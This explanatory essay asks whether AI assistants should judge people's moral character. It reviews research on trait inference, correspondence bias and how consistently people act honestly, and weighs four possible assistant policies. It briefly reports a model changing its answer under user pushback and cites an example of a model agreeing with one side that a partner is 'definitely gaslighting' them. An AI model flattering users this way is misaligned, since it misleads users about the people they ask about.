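# Should AI assistants make moral judgements about people's character?

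## What is a dispositional moral attribution, and who asks an assistant for one?

A dispositional moral attribution is a statement that a person has a lasting morally good or bad trait, such as "he is dishonest" or "she is a good person". A disposition is a tendency that someone carries from one situation to the next, so the statement also covers conduct that nobody has seen yet. Some users of AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini want a moral verdict on someone they are discussing, such as a boss who took the credit or a politician who changed sides. The assistant can judge what the person did, or it can go further and judge what the person is like.

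Suppose a user writes that her boyfriend hid a debt from her and asks, "Is he a liar?" An assistant could answer in at least five ways.

| Kind of statement | An answer of that kind |
|---|---|
| Act evaluation | "Hiding the debt from you was wrong." |
| Motive attribution | "He hid it because he was afraid you would leave." |
| Pattern statement | "This is the third time he has hidden money trouble from you." |
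| Trait adjective | "He is dishonest." |
| Noun label | "Yes, he is a liar." |

Only the trait adjective and the noun label are dispositional moral attributions. In conversation, people switch between the five kinds of answer without noticing, but each kind needs different evidence.

### What would make each answer true

An act evaluation is a moral judgement of something a person did. To support "hiding the debt was wrong", the assistant needs the facts of the act (the debt existed, he knew about it, and he deliberately kept it from her) and a moral reason, such as that they share the rent and his debt puts her at risk. It doesn't need to know about the rest of his life, because the judgement holds even if he has never hidden anything else. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes so that someone else will believe it. If she once asked whether he owed money and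 he said no, he lied. If the subject never came up, he concealed the debt, which may be just as bad, but he didn't lie, so "liar" is the wrong word even for this one act.

A motive attribution is a statement about why a person did a particular thing. His silence could come from fear that she would leave, from shame, or from a plan to go on borrowing. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, studied this difficulty in a very simple game, where one player chooses between two fixed splits of points and the other has no say. Even there, a single choice can fit generosity, guilt, a wish to come out ahead or indifference.

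Seeing more choices helps an observer tell motives apart. A chooser who gets 3 points either way and gives the other player 3 rather than 1 may care about the other player, or may only dislike being ahead. If she next gets 3 points either way but can give the other player 3 or 5, she will pick 5 if she cares about the other player, but will have no reason to prefer either if she only dislikes being ahead. The observer in the model that Stanley and colleagues built makes inferences in a similar way. It starts with a probability for every combination of weights that a chooser might put on her own points, the other player's points and the gap between them. After each choice, it multiplies each combination's probability by how likely a chooser with those weights would be to make that choice. In symbols, p(θ | choice) ∝ p(choice | θ) × p(θ), where θ stands for the weights. Combinations that fit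 the choices better therefore become more probable relative to the others.

In the boyfriend's case, learning another fact serves the same purpose as a further round. If he told his brother about the debt and asked him to keep quiet, shame becomes a less likely motive and fear of losing her a more likely one. His own account of his motive is also evidence, though he has an obvious reason to choose the more flattering one.

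A pattern statement reports that a person repeatedly did the same kind of thing, without claiming that a trait explains it. The evidence is a list of occasions, and the hard part is deciding which ones belong on it. A man's hidden loan and hidden credit card probably belong together, but it is less clear that a fib to his mother about her cooking belongs with them. The list also means little without the occasions when he could have hidden something but disclosed it, and a user who has just found out about a debt is unlikely to mention those.

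"He is dishonest" means that he tends to deceive when the truth would put him at a disadvantage, that he does so in more than one part of his life, and that he will probably go on doing so. This goes beyond any list of his past lies. It also implies that he is less honest than most people, since nearly everyone has lied and the word would fit nearly everyone if one lie were enough. Good evidence would cover years and come from his work and friendships as well as his finances. It would have to include the times he told an awkward truth, and rule out the situation as the explanation, since an ordinarily honest man in a panic about money may hide a debt too. Observers tend to skip that last step, which psychologists call the fundamental attribution error.

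Judging a person also requires a way to combine acts. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* that the people whom users describe to assistants have rarely done just one thing. A friend may have lied once and helped many times. Judging the friend, and not only the lie, requires a rule for weighing the lie against the help. A judge might add the acts up, average them, or let the worst one dominate. To test how language models combine acts, Zhang and colleagues first have a model compare people who have each done one thing, drawn from a stock of 229 acts, and then compare people who have each done two.

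A noun label such as "liar" goes a little further than an adjective such as "dishonest". Someone can be somewhat dishonest, or dishonest only about money, but calling him a liar puts him in a class of people. Even if we knew exactly how dishonest he was, it would be hard to name the further fact that puts him in that class. Some evidence suggests that people do not need such classes to understand each other. Participants in the point-splitting game had to predict what another player would choose, and Stanley and colleagues found that a model with graded motives matched those predictions better than over 15,000 models that sorted players into types. The game was played in a laboratory for small stakes, so the result applies only by analogy to judgements about lovers and debts.

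Grammar is an unreliable guide to whether a speaker is judging an act or a disposition. *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (Ayad and Mitra, 2026) used the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole as source material. People there describe a quarrel, and readers vote for one of four verdicts, among them "You're the Asshole" and "No Assholes Here". Although these verdicts use a noun for a kind of person, voters are usually judging who was in the wrong this time. The girlfriend's question has the same ambiguity. She may mean "did he lie to me?", which asks about an act, or "can I believe him from now on?", which asks about a disposition. Conversely, "only a dishonest man would do that" sounds like a comment on the act but is a claim about the man.

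### Praise and denial

"You're a good person" is as much a dispositional attribution as "he is a liar." If the girlfriend mentions that she paid off part of the debt and the assistant replies that she is a generous person, it has inferred a lasting trait from one act, which is no safer than inferring an unflattering one. Denials can also attribute character. If the assistant says "No, he isn't a liar, he was just scared," it has inferred both a basically honest character and a motive from the same single message. A reply such as "One hidden debt doesn't settle that" makes no claim about his character.

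Traits that carry no moral praise or blame fall outside the subject. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes a user who asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer back and forth when the user objected. Claude Opus 4.7 replied that the texts were not clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. Neither trait is a vice, but the reply distinguishes the texts from their author, as replies in moral cases should too.

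### How often people ask

Researchers have counted requests for advice, but none of the counts cited here separates out questions about character. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In roughly 6% of these, users sought personal guidance, and 12% of those conversations were about relationships. That is about 4,500 conversations, or 0.7% of the filtered sample. Anthropic counted users who asked what they should do ("Should I…?"). Someone who asks "Is he a liar?" wants an assessment, so the count may have missed them unless they also asked whether to leave him.

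The share depends heavily on the definition and on whose conversations researchers study. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) examined 10,000 English opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of older ChatGPT conversations, and classified 92 of them (0.9%) as seeking advice. In 23 of those, the user faced a conflict between values. Opening messages are a poor place to look, because people often bring up personal relationships later in the conversation. But the collection does contain relevant questions. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) drew on it for everyday ethical questions, and lists guilt, forgiveness, family conflict and honesty among the topics on which users wanted advice.

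Counting people instead of messages gives a larger figure, because someone who asks an assistant about a quarrel once is counted, however many other messages they send. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026), a survey from May 2026, found that 27% of American adult internet users use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. Of these, 53% agreed that they turn to it for advice on difficult situations with other people, which is about one in seven of all American adult internet users. One respondent reported telling the chatbot about a relationship and asking "what did I do wrong?", which is a question about acts. The survey did not measure how many go on to ask what kind of person they are.

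### Whom they ask about

The person under judgement may be the user. *Who's in Charge?*, a study of real conversations, describes users who kept asking an assistant (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) 

whether they were doing the right thing, on matters from spending to dating, and who came to accept its account of their behaviour as pathological or virtuous. A user who asks "am I a bad person?" knows far more about the facts than the assistant does, and will hear the verdict directly.

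The boyfriend is a private person, so the assistant has no public record to consult, and he isn't there to answer. Everything the assistant knows about him comes from someone who is angry with him, perhaps rightly. Anthropic gives an example of a bad answer in which a model hears one side and agrees that a user's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them.

When a user asks whether a living public figure, such as a senator, is a racist, both the user and the assistant can check the senator's speeches, votes and interviews. The senator also has a reputation to lose, and many users may ask the same assistant the same question. Historical figures have no future conduct to predict and are not alive to defend their reputations. A user who asks "Was Stalin cruel?" is asking for a summary of a finished life, and historians have already argued over the documents.

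### Whose statement it is

An assistant can write "he is a liar" without asserting it. If it reports that the user's sister called him a liar, the report is true as long as she did, even if he is honest. If it helps the user write him a message that says "you are a liar", the accusation is the user's. If one character in a short story calls another a liar, the accusation isn't about a real person, unless the character is a thinly disguised version of one.

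Role-play is harder to classify. A user may ask the assistant to play a blunt friend and then ask that friend the question about her boyfriend. The assistant gives the verdict in the role of the friend, but she may well still believe it after the role-play ends. If she steps out of the role-play and asks "do you really think so?", the assistant's answer is its own assertion.

Some scholars doubt that a language model can make such an assertion in any full sense. Ayad and Mitra argue that a moral judgement requires a system of values that people form over a life in society, so anyone who asks a model for one is already treating it as human. Their conclusion depends on that premise, which is open to dispute. Users are divided too. In the full tables for the May 2026 survey, Rainie and Husser (2026) report that 42% of those who use AI for personal purposes agree that it makes moral judgements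 about right and wrong, while 28% disagree. Either way, when an assistant writes "he is a liar" outside a quotation or story, the girlfriend has received a verdict on her boyfriend and may act on it.

### Four candidate policies

A developer that wants its assistant to handle these questions consistently could choose among four policies:

- Flat ban: the assistant never applies a moral trait term to a real person in its own voice.
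- Report-only policy: the assistant relays others' judgements of character, with their source, and gives none of its own.
- Act-first default: the assistant judges acts and states patterns, and adds a trait judgement only when the user asks for one and the record meets a stated threshold.
- Free judgement: the assistant judges character whenever a candid, informed person would.

All four allow the assistant to tell the girlfriend that hiding the debt was wrong. They may not differ much over "Is he a liar?" when her message is the only evidence, since a candid, informed person might also decline to answer from one hidden debt. They differ more as the evidence grows. If she adds that he has lied to her about money for six years, and has also lied to his employer and sister, free judgement permits a plain yes but a flat ban still does not.

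## How do people infer character from acts, and where do they go wrong?

People who hear that a man hid a debt often judge his character before they think about why he hid it. Gilbert, Pelham and Krull (1988), in *On Cognitive Busyness*, divide this inference into three steps. The observer categorises the act (he concealed something), characterises the actor (he is dishonest), and then corrects that impression for the situation (he was about to lose his flat, and many people would have kept quiet). In their account, the first two steps take little effort, but the third takes attention and people often don't finish it.

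Most of the classic experiments on these steps are about political attitudes, anxiety or general knowledge. People infer honesty and kindness a little differently.

### The trait comes to mind unasked

Winter and Uleman (1984) tested whether readers infer traits without being asked. They had students memorise sentences such as "The librarian carries the old woman's groceries across the street", which implies that the librarian is helpful but doesn't say so. The students later tried to recall the sentences, with the implied trait ("helpful") as a cue for some, a word closely associated with part of the sentence (such as "books" for the librarian) for others, and no cue for the rest. They recalled the most with the trait cues, yet were unaware of having inferred any traits. A cue works best when it matches something stored with the sentence, so Winter and Uleman concluded that the students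 had stored the trait while reading.

Bassili and Smith (1986), in *On the Spontaneity of Trait Attribution*, questioned how spontaneously people infer traits and argued that the reader's strategy plays a part. A simpler worry about the method is that the word "helpful" might make people think of carrying groceries during recall, even if they inferred no trait while reading.

A different memory test avoids that problem. Todorov and Uleman, in *The person reference process in spontaneous trait inferences*, showed participants two faces and a sentence about one of them. Participants later saw a face with a trait word and had to say whether that word had been in the sentence. They wrongly remembered the implied trait more often when it appeared with the face of the person who had acted than with the other face. This held for a set of 120 faces and after a week's delay, so participants had attached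 the trait to a particular person. Across 86 publications with 13,630 participants, the average effect in research of this kind is 0.59 standard deviations, which is moderate to large, but it varies considerably with the type of test.

It is less clear that readers infer a lasting trait first. In one memory test with response deadlines, inferred goals showed up within 350 milliseconds, while inferred traits appeared only when readers had no deadline. *Spontaneous State Inferences* (Kruse, 2022) examines whether readers infer passing states as well as traits. Readers can infer both "he was frightened" and "he is a coward" from the same sentence.

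People can even attribute a trait to the wrong person. In what psychologists call spontaneous trait transference, people who describe someone else's behaviour can seem to have the traits it implies (*Re-examining Spontaneous Trait Transference from an Attributional Perspective*, 2025). A woman who describes her boyfriend's lies, for example, may come across as slightly dishonest herself.

### The correction stops short

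The best-known evidence on the third step comes from *The Attribution of Attitudes* (Jones and Harris, 1967). In the first experiment, 51 Duke University students read a short essay on Castro's Cuba, supposedly another student's exam answer. Some were told that the writer had chosen which side to take, and others that the exam question had set the side. The students then estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour). The second experiment replaced the exam with a college debate, in which a team adviser either assigned the side or let the debater choose.

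| Experiment and condition | Estimate after pro-Castro text | Estimate after anti-Castro text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, writer chose | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| First, side assigned | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |
| Second, writer chose | 57.7 | 22.9 | 34.8 |
| Second, side assigned | 41.3 | 23.7 | 17.6 |

Readers did take the assignment into account, since it halved the gap in both experiments. But if an assigned essay carried no information about its writer, the gap should have vanished. Inattention doesn't explain why it remained, because in the second experiment readers of the assigned pro-Castro speech rated the debater's freedom at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. Jones and Harris also had some readers first write an assigned speech themselves, but this didn't narrow the gap.

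Readers disagreed widely, which the averages don't show. In the first experiment, the variance of the estimates for the assigned pro-Castro essay was almost ten times the next largest. Some readers dismissed the essay almost entirely, while others took it nearly at face value. Readers who were more favourable to Castro also tended to attribute more favourable views to this writer. The correlation was 0.50 in the first experiment and 0.93 in the comparable group of the second, although that group had only seven members. Readers seem to have relied on their own opinions when the act and the situation suggested different conclusions.

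A third experiment used taped speeches for and against racial segregation. Even when the experimenter had assigned the side, listeners thought the speaker held matching views. They also inferred the speaker's views on subjects the speech hadn't mentioned, such as trade unions and states' rights.

Ross, Amabile and Steinmetz (1977) found something similar with a quiz. They randomly made one student in each pair the questioner, who wrote ten hard questions from their own knowledge, and the other the contestant, who got about four right. Anyone who chooses the questions will look knowledgeable, but observers still rated the questioners at about 82 out of 100 for general knowledge and the contestants at about 49. Contestants gave the questioners about 67 and themselves about 41, while questioners rated the two nearly equal.

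Gibbins and Walker (1996), in *Social roles, social norms, and self-presentation in the quiz effect*, suggest that the players were partly being modest. Modesty could explain why contestants rated themselves low and questioners claimed no advantage, but it can't explain the observers' ratings, because the observers weren't rating themselves.

### Distraction makes it worse

If correction takes attention, a distracted observer should correct less. Gilbert and colleagues tested this with 47 female students, who watched seven silent clips of a woman in conversation. In five clips she looked very anxious. For half of the students, the subtitles in those five clips showed topics that would make most people nervous, such as her sexual fantasies or public humiliation. For the other half, they showed topics such as world travel. Half of each group also had to memorise the topics.

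Students with nothing to memorise used the subtitles when judging how anxious the woman was in her daily life. On a 13-point scale, they rated her 7.79 if the topics were embarrassing and 10.31 if they were relaxing. Students who were memorising rated her almost the same in both cases, at 8.88 and 9.28. Yet they remembered the topics better than the others did, so they knew what situation she was in but didn't use that knowledge to judge her.

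In a second experiment, students heard a man read a speech for or against legal abortion and knew that the experimenter had assigned his side. Among students who only listened, average ratings of his true attitude differed by 3.3 points between the two speeches. The difference was 6.4 points among those who expected to write an assigned speech themselves. Both experiments were small, with 10 to 13 people in each group, and Gilbert and colleagues dropped 16 of the 63 students in the second who suspected a trick. The pattern fits the three-step account, but the exact sizes of the differences deserve little weight.

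They also describe the bias in undistracted observers as reliable but "very small". That is hard to reconcile with the Castro experiments, where half of the gap remained when writers were assigned their position.

### How much of this is an error?

People often confuse correspondence bias, the fundamental attribution error and the actor-observer asymmetry. Correspondence bias, as Gilbert and Malone define it in a 1995 review, is people's tendency to conclude that someone was predisposed to act in a certain way even when logic suggests they should not draw that conclusion. The fundamental attribution error is one explanation of that tendency, namely that people underrate how much situations cause behaviour and overrate how much dispositions do. Someone could show the bias for another reason, such as being too busy to use what they knew about the situation. The actor-observer asymmetry is the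 claim that people explain others' conduct more by disposition and their own more by situation. A Lumen Learning textbook gives the example "Cejay is a generous person", but "I am generous in some situations".

Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the “Bias” in “The Correspondence Bias”*, deny that the classic results show faulty reasoning. Observers are logically required to ignore an act only if the situation would have made everyone do it, and few situations are that strong. When Sherman (1980) told students to write an essay supporting a controversial school policy, only about 67% complied. If some opponents of Castro would likewise have refused an assignment to write a pro-Castro essay, a finished essay is some evidence that its writer isn't a fierce opponent.

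Their model makes this precise. Let a be the probability that someone acts in a certain way, s the push from the situation and d the person's disposition. Then

log(a / (1 − a)) = s + d

A museum visitor with a generosity of d = 1 who passes a donation jar under no pressure (s = 0) donates 73% of the time. If a watching guard raises that to 92%, the guard's presence corresponds to an s of about 1.5. An observer who sees a donation estimates d by starting with a prior belief about how generous visitors are and updating it by Bayes' rule. In one example, where the average visitor has d = 0, a donation made under no pressure raises the estimate of d to 0.39. The estimate rises to 0.75 if the jar is missing and the visitor leaves money anyway, but only to 0.08 if the guard has pleaded that the museum will close without help.

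With this model, Walker and colleagues reproduce the pattern of the Castro results. More than 98% of neutral people would have to comply for an observer to learn almost nothing from the assigned essay. The model also accounts for a finding that the fundamental attribution error can't explain. When Quattrone (1982) told people a writer's attitude and asked how far the experiment had influenced the essay, they overestimated the situation's influence, the reverse of the usual bias. In further support, Walker, Christenfeld and Vul report in *Successes of the Intuitive Psychologist* that observers of the quiz game estimated the questioner's advantage surprisingly well.

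The experiments may also have encouraged participants to make the inference. Carleton College's *Possible Explanations* describes the psychologist Arthur Miller's argument that participants assume a researcher wouldn't ask them to judge a writer from an essay unless the essay revealed something about the writer.

This makes some inference from a constrained act reasonable, but it doesn't show that people infer the right amount. Walker and colleagues reproduced the pattern of the classic results but deliberately didn't fit the size of the effects, and they accept that people may misjudge how strong situations are. Such mistakes can cost people money. In *Confusing Context with Character*, Han, Liu and Loewenstein (2023) randomly assigned people to play a game that encourages either cooperation or selfishness. Participants were then willing to pay to receive what a partner from the cooperative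 game chose to give away, rather than what a partner from the selfish game chose to give. Because the games were assigned at random, there was no reason to expect the first partner to be more generous. Playing both games themselves reduced participants' bias, and seeing how each partner behaved in both games eliminated it.

So the Castro students may have reasoned well from a fair guess about the assignment, but the players in this experiment made a mistake because they had seen each partner in only one setting. Ordinary life is closer to the experiment, since most people know their boss only at work.

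### Explaining oneself and explaining others

Malle (2006) pooled 173 published studies and found almost no overall actor-observer asymmetry, the supposed tendency to explain our own behaviour by our situation and other people's by their character. Textbooks had long treated the asymmetry as settled, but the average effect was between −0.016 and 0.095 standard deviations, depending on how he measured it. The asymmetry did appear for bad events, but it reversed for good ones, and the two cancelled out. This looks more like self-flattery than a general difference between actors and observers.

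The asymmetry also held when actor and observer were close to each other. The girlfriend's question from the previous section concerns a bad event and a man she knows intimately, so both conditions apply. If he told the story, he would probably attribute more of what happened to circumstances than she does.

### Culture and replication

Joan Miller (1984) asked adults in the United States and Hindu adults in India to explain good and bad things that people they knew had done. About 40% of the Americans' reasons referred to general dispositions, compared with fewer than 20% of the Indians' reasons. The Indians referred more to roles and circumstances. Young children in the two countries hardly differed, which suggests that people learn to explain acts by disposition as they grow up.

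The correspondence bias is not unique to Americans. Choi and Nisbett (1998) ran a version of the assigned-essay experiment with Koreans and Americans, and both groups showed the bias. When participants first had to write an assigned essay themselves using the same set of arguments, the Koreans corrected for the bias more, but the Americans did not. The two cultures seem to differ more in how readily people use information about the situation than in whether they infer a disposition.

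People infer a writer's attitude from an essay even when the writer was assigned a side, and this finding is among the most reliable in social psychology. In 2018 the Many Labs 2 project, in which laboratories around the world repeated well-known experiments, had more than 7,000 people judge the writer of an assigned essay on capital punishment. Their estimates of the writer's attitude differed by about 1.8 standard deviations depending on the side assigned, a very large effect. Whether this inference is an error depends on how much an assigned essay reveals about the writer's own view.

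People also differ in how strongly they show the bias. In *Individual Differences in Correspondence Bias*, Scopelliti, Min and colleagues cite survey evidence that most American adults show it, whatever their demographic group. They found that people who scored high on a scale measuring neglect of external pressures were more likely to blame others for harmful accidents and to believe coerced confessions.

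### Why one bad act outweighs several good ones

Reeder and Brewer (1979) proposed that observers hold different assumptions about different kinds of trait. They expect an honest person to behave honestly nearly all the time, but they expect a dishonest person to behave honestly too, whenever lying doesn't pay. Observers can therefore infer more from a dishonest act than from an honest one, which either kind of person might do. The reverse is true of ability. A strong chess player sometimes loses to a beginner, but a beginner doesn't beat a grandmaster, so one brilliant game reveals more than one poor one. Skowronski and Carlston (1987) confirmed both patterns, finding that participants gave more weight to dishonest acts than to honest ones, and to clever acts than to stupid ones.

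One bad act can be much stronger evidence about character than one good act. Suppose an honest man would hide a debt from his partner on 1 occasion in 20, and a dishonest man on 10 in 20. One concealment multiplies the odds that he is dishonest by 10 (10/20 divided by 1/20), while one disclosure divides them by only 1.9 (19/20 divided by 10/20). Four disclosures would be needed to outweigh one concealment. Giving more weight to the bad act is therefore correct, provided that honest people do hide debts this rarely. If honest people in money trouble hide debts on 5 occasions in 20, the concealment only doubles the odds.

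Bad impressions are nonetheless easier to change in some circumstances. Siegel, Mathys and colleagues (2018) had participants predict the choices of two strangers who could earn money by giving someone else painful electric shocks. One stranger was much more willing to do this than the other. Participants felt less certain about the harsher stranger's character and revised their view more when they saw new choices. The researchers suggest that this is useful because a person who wrongly gives up on someone loses a relationship and has little chance to discover the mistake.

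This finding is compatible with older work that seems to point the other way. Reeder and Coovert (1986) described a person, added an act that clashed with the description, and found that a bad act damaged a good reputation more than a good act repaired a bad one. A bad impression can soften, but only if the observer keeps watching. In the older study, a single good act was weak evidence, for the reason Reeder and Brewer gave. Participants in the newer study watched a long run of choices, each of which bore directly on how much harm the stranger would do for money.

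### Judging acts in order to judge people

Uhlmann, Pizarro and Diermeier (2015) argue that a main purpose of moral judgement is to find out who would make a safe friend, partner or colleague. On this person-centred account, acts matter largely as evidence about that. If they are right, one act could be less wrong than another and still reveal a worse character.

Tannenbaum, Uhlmann and Diermeier (2011) asked participants about two men who had each learned that a girlfriend had been unfaithful. One beat the girlfriend and the other beat her cat. Participants thought that beating the girlfriend was the worse act, but that the man who beat the cat had the worse character. Judgements of an act and of a person's character can also differ when someone kills one stranger to save several. Observers may agree that this was the right decision and still trust the person less for being able to make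 it.

Motives help to explain how an act and a character can come apart. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, analyse ratings by two groups of people, 125 and 742 strong, of a doctor who either kept silent about fraudulent billing or reported it. In the smaller group, reporting the fraud raised the rating of the doctor's character by 1.23 points on a six-point scale. Raters saw a much stronger sense of duty in the doctor who reported (up 2.55 points) but no greater wish to help others, and they also saw more desire to harm a colleague (up 0.66). The more hostile a rater thought the doctor was, the lower the character rating tended to be. These are correlations between answers that people gave together, so they don't prove that raters worked out the motive first. (Language models gave broadly similar character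 ratings but saw less hostility.)

The person-centred account explains why "what he did was wrong" can feel incomplete to someone deciding whether to stay with him. But it goes too far as a theory of all moral judgement, because people evidently care about what happened as well as who did it. If two equally drunk drivers set off for home and one hits a child, most people would punish that driver more, even though both drivers' choices reveal the same recklessness. Cushman (2008) found that judgements of punishment depend heavily on the harm caused, while judgements of wrongness depend mainly on what the person intended and believed.

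### Judging from a short written account

Someone who reads about a stranger's conduct starts with an inference the writer has already made. When a woman writes "He lied to me about money again", she has already categorised the act and hinted at a trait. The reader can undo some of this by establishing what she asked him, what he answered and when she found out. If she never asked, the reader should drop the word "lied" first.

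The situation is harder to recover. In the first experiment by Gilbert and colleagues, subtitles told the observers what the woman was talking about, and those with nothing to memorise corrected for it. A message from an angry partner may contain no such information, so even the most careful reader can't make the correction. Following the model that Walker and colleagues built, a reader can ask how many ordinary people would have done the same in the same position. The act reveals almost nothing about the person who did it if nearly everyone would have, and a lot if hardly anyone would have. A reader who can't give even a rough answer doesn't yet know how much the act reveals.

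Short accounts also tend to leave out the times he was open about money. Each omitted disclosure is weak evidence of honesty, but there may be dozens over several years. Readers are unlikely to hear about him again, so they miss any later conduct that might have softened a bad impression.

Arthur Miller's point about experiments also applies here. A writer who ends with "is he a liar?" implies that the paragraph contains enough to decide, but often it doesn't, and one more fact would help more than a closer reading. For example, the boyfriend may have admitted to an earlier debt. If she responded by threatening to leave, many honest people in his position might have hidden the next one, but far fewer would have if she had calmly helped him pay it off.

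## How well does past conduct predict future conduct?

Calling someone dishonest is partly a prediction about how they will act, so its accuracy depends partly on how closely people's later conduct follows their earlier conduct. Psychologists usually measure this with a correlation, a number that is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall together exactly.

In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. A child might mark a test with the answer key within reach, or report the score from an athletic contest nobody else had watched. The children didn't know that the researchers could check. Hartshorne and May reported in *Studies in Deceit* (1928) that one test of honesty correlated with another at about 0.23 on average. If scores follow a bell curve, a child in the more honest half on one test has a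 57% chance of being in the more honest half on another, compared with 50% if the tests were unrelated.

Children were far more consistent when the temptation stayed the same. Copying from an answer key correlated at nearly 0.8 with copying from a key on a similar test months later. But honesty is supposed to extend to other situations, and low correlations across different situations turned out to be typical. The most talkative guest at a party, for example, is often not the most talkative person in a seminar. William Fleeson recounts in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004) that Walter Mischel reviewed several studies of this kind of consistency in 1968 and found no correlations above about 0.3 to 0.4.

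### Why averages do better

Whether a child cheats on a particular test depends partly on the child and partly on the day, such as who sat nearby and how much the child wanted the prize. Suppose each score is the sum of a steady part, which the child brings to every test, and a chance part, which is different each time. Scale the scores so that their variance is 1. If two tests correlate at r, the steady part accounts for r of the variance and the chance part for 1 − r. Averaging k tests leaves the steady part as it was but divides the variance of the chance part by k, because lucky and unlucky days tend to cancel out. The steady part's share of the variance in the average is therefore

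r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. Psychologists call the result the reliability of the average, and it is also the correlation to expect between the average of these k tests and the average of k similar ones. For ten tests that correlate at 0.23,

(10 × 0.23) / (1 + 9 × 0.23) = 2.3 / 3.07 ≈ 0.75

A child who ranks in the more honest half over ten tests has a 77% chance of ranking in that half again over the next ten. The result of a single test is harder to predict because it depends more on luck.

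| Past tests averaged | Correlation with the average of as many new tests | Correlation with one new test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 30 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

The last column never exceeds √0.23, or about 0.48, however many past tests go into the average. A long record of the boyfriend's conduct therefore predicts how honest he will be over the next ten years much better than it predicts whether he will tell the truth about next month's bank statement.

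Seymour Epstein showed in 1979 that reliability climbs in this way in real data, including self-ratings, ratings by others and observed behaviour. Mischel and Philip Peake objected in 1982 that averaging many occasions of one kind mostly helps to predict that kind. They had measured 19 kinds of conscientious behaviour, such as attending lectures, in 63 students at Carleton College. Even after they averaged repeated observations of each kind, one kind correlated with another at only 0.13 on average. Six years of lies about money are therefore good evidence about a person's future conduct with money, but much weaker evidence about their other conduct. By the formula, an average over all 19 kinds would still have a reliability of 0.74, so a general trait may exist, but finding it takes evidence from many parts of a person's life.

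Fleeson applied the same idea to daily life. Participants in the studies he summarises typically record their behaviour several times a day for a few weeks, rating it from 1 to 7 on five traits such as extraversion and agreeableness. A typical person's behaviour varied more between occasions than average behaviour varied between people. Yet people's averages in one week correlated with their averages in another at about 0.9. Fleeson concludes that a personality is best thought of as a distribution of behaviour. Nearly everyone is sometimes rude and sometimes kind, but how rude or kind a person is on average changes little from week to week.

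The 0.9 figure probably overstates how stable moral character is. Honesty wasn't one of the five traits, and people who rate themselves may be reporting a stable self-image. Most people also spend time in much the same places and with much the same people from week to week, so some of the consistency may come from their circumstances.

### Do people who cheat once cheat again?

The University of Marburg's *New publication on the consistency of dishonest behavior in structurally comparable situations* (2024) describes a strict test of this question by Isabel Thielmann and three colleagues. They gave 1,916 people three chances, up to three years apart, to gain by misreporting something nobody could check, such as a coin toss. The reward was either money or escape from a tedious task.

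Since nobody could check individual claims, the researchers estimated dishonesty from the number of wins people claimed. Suppose a game gives everyone a 25% chance of winning, but 40% claim to have won. The extra 15% must come from the 75% who lost, so about 0.15 / 0.75 = 20% of the losers lied. Thielmann and her colleagues developed a statistical model to estimate how consistently people behaved across the three occasions, and found strong consistency in most cases.

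In the Max Planck Society's *Once a Liar, always a Liar* (2025), Thielmann says older research found so little consistency because it compared very different situations, whereas her three tasks had the same structure. Her explanation fits the findings on schoolchildren, who were consistent about answer keys but not about honesty in general. She also warns against generalising too much from one situation to another, although the article's title could encourage readers to do so.

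Smaller studies are less encouraging. Leisge, Kaczmarek and Schaefer (2024), in *How often do you cheat*, gave 63 students three tasks and secretly checked their answers. The students had to spot differences between pictures (half the pairs had none), throw at a target and do a strength exercise. 13% were honest every time, 16% cheated every time and the other 71% did some of each. About half the students cheated on any given task. If cheating on one task were unrelated to cheating on another, about 12.5% would cheat on all three and 12.5% on none, which is close to what happened. Leisge and colleagues nevertheless call the extent of cheating stable, because a test didn't find that it varied by more than a small amount. With only 63 students, that result is weak evidence of stability.

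Keller and Kiss (2024), in *Who Cheats*, tested 567 Hungarian pupils twice, about seven months apart, with a dice game that showed which pupils cheated. Few cheated both times, and Keller and Kiss conclude that adolescents cheat more on impulse than by disposition. However, the pupils took the first test unsupervised at home and the second supervised at school. There would also be few repeat cheats if few pupils cheated in either test.

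Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig combined 565 experiments on dishonesty and found that both the person and the situation matter. A diary study by Serota, Levine and Docan-Morgan gives a rough idea of how much each matters outside the laboratory. For 91 days, 632 people reported how often they lied. Stable differences between people accounted for about 58% of the variation, and day-to-day changes within each person for about 42%. Roughly three-quarters of the participants lied rarely throughout, and a few prolific liars told most of the lies. The data are self-reported and nearly 90% of the lies were white lies, so the results may not apply to more serious deception, such as hiding debts.

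### Which situational experiments have held up?

Philosophers who doubt that people have broad character traits often cite three experiments in which a detail of the situation seemed to determine how people behaved. Some of these experiments have held up better than others.

In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) sent 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary to another building to give a short talk. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Among students with time to spare, 63% offered some help, compared with 45% of those due straight away and 10% of those already late. Several students on their way to speak about the Good Samaritan stepped over the man.

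The groups were tiny. In the unhurried group 5 of 8 students helped, and in the late group 1 of 10 did. Of those due to talk about the Samaritan, 53% helped, against 29% of the others. Darley and Batson treated this difference as no effect because it wasn't statistically significant, but 40 people are too few to rule out a real one, as Anthony Greenwald objected in 1975. Darley and Batson also suggest that some late students were torn because the experimenter, who was waiting, needed them too. A 1978 follow-up by Batson and other colleagues supported that reading, finding that hurry reduced helping mainly when students thought the experimenter was counting on them.

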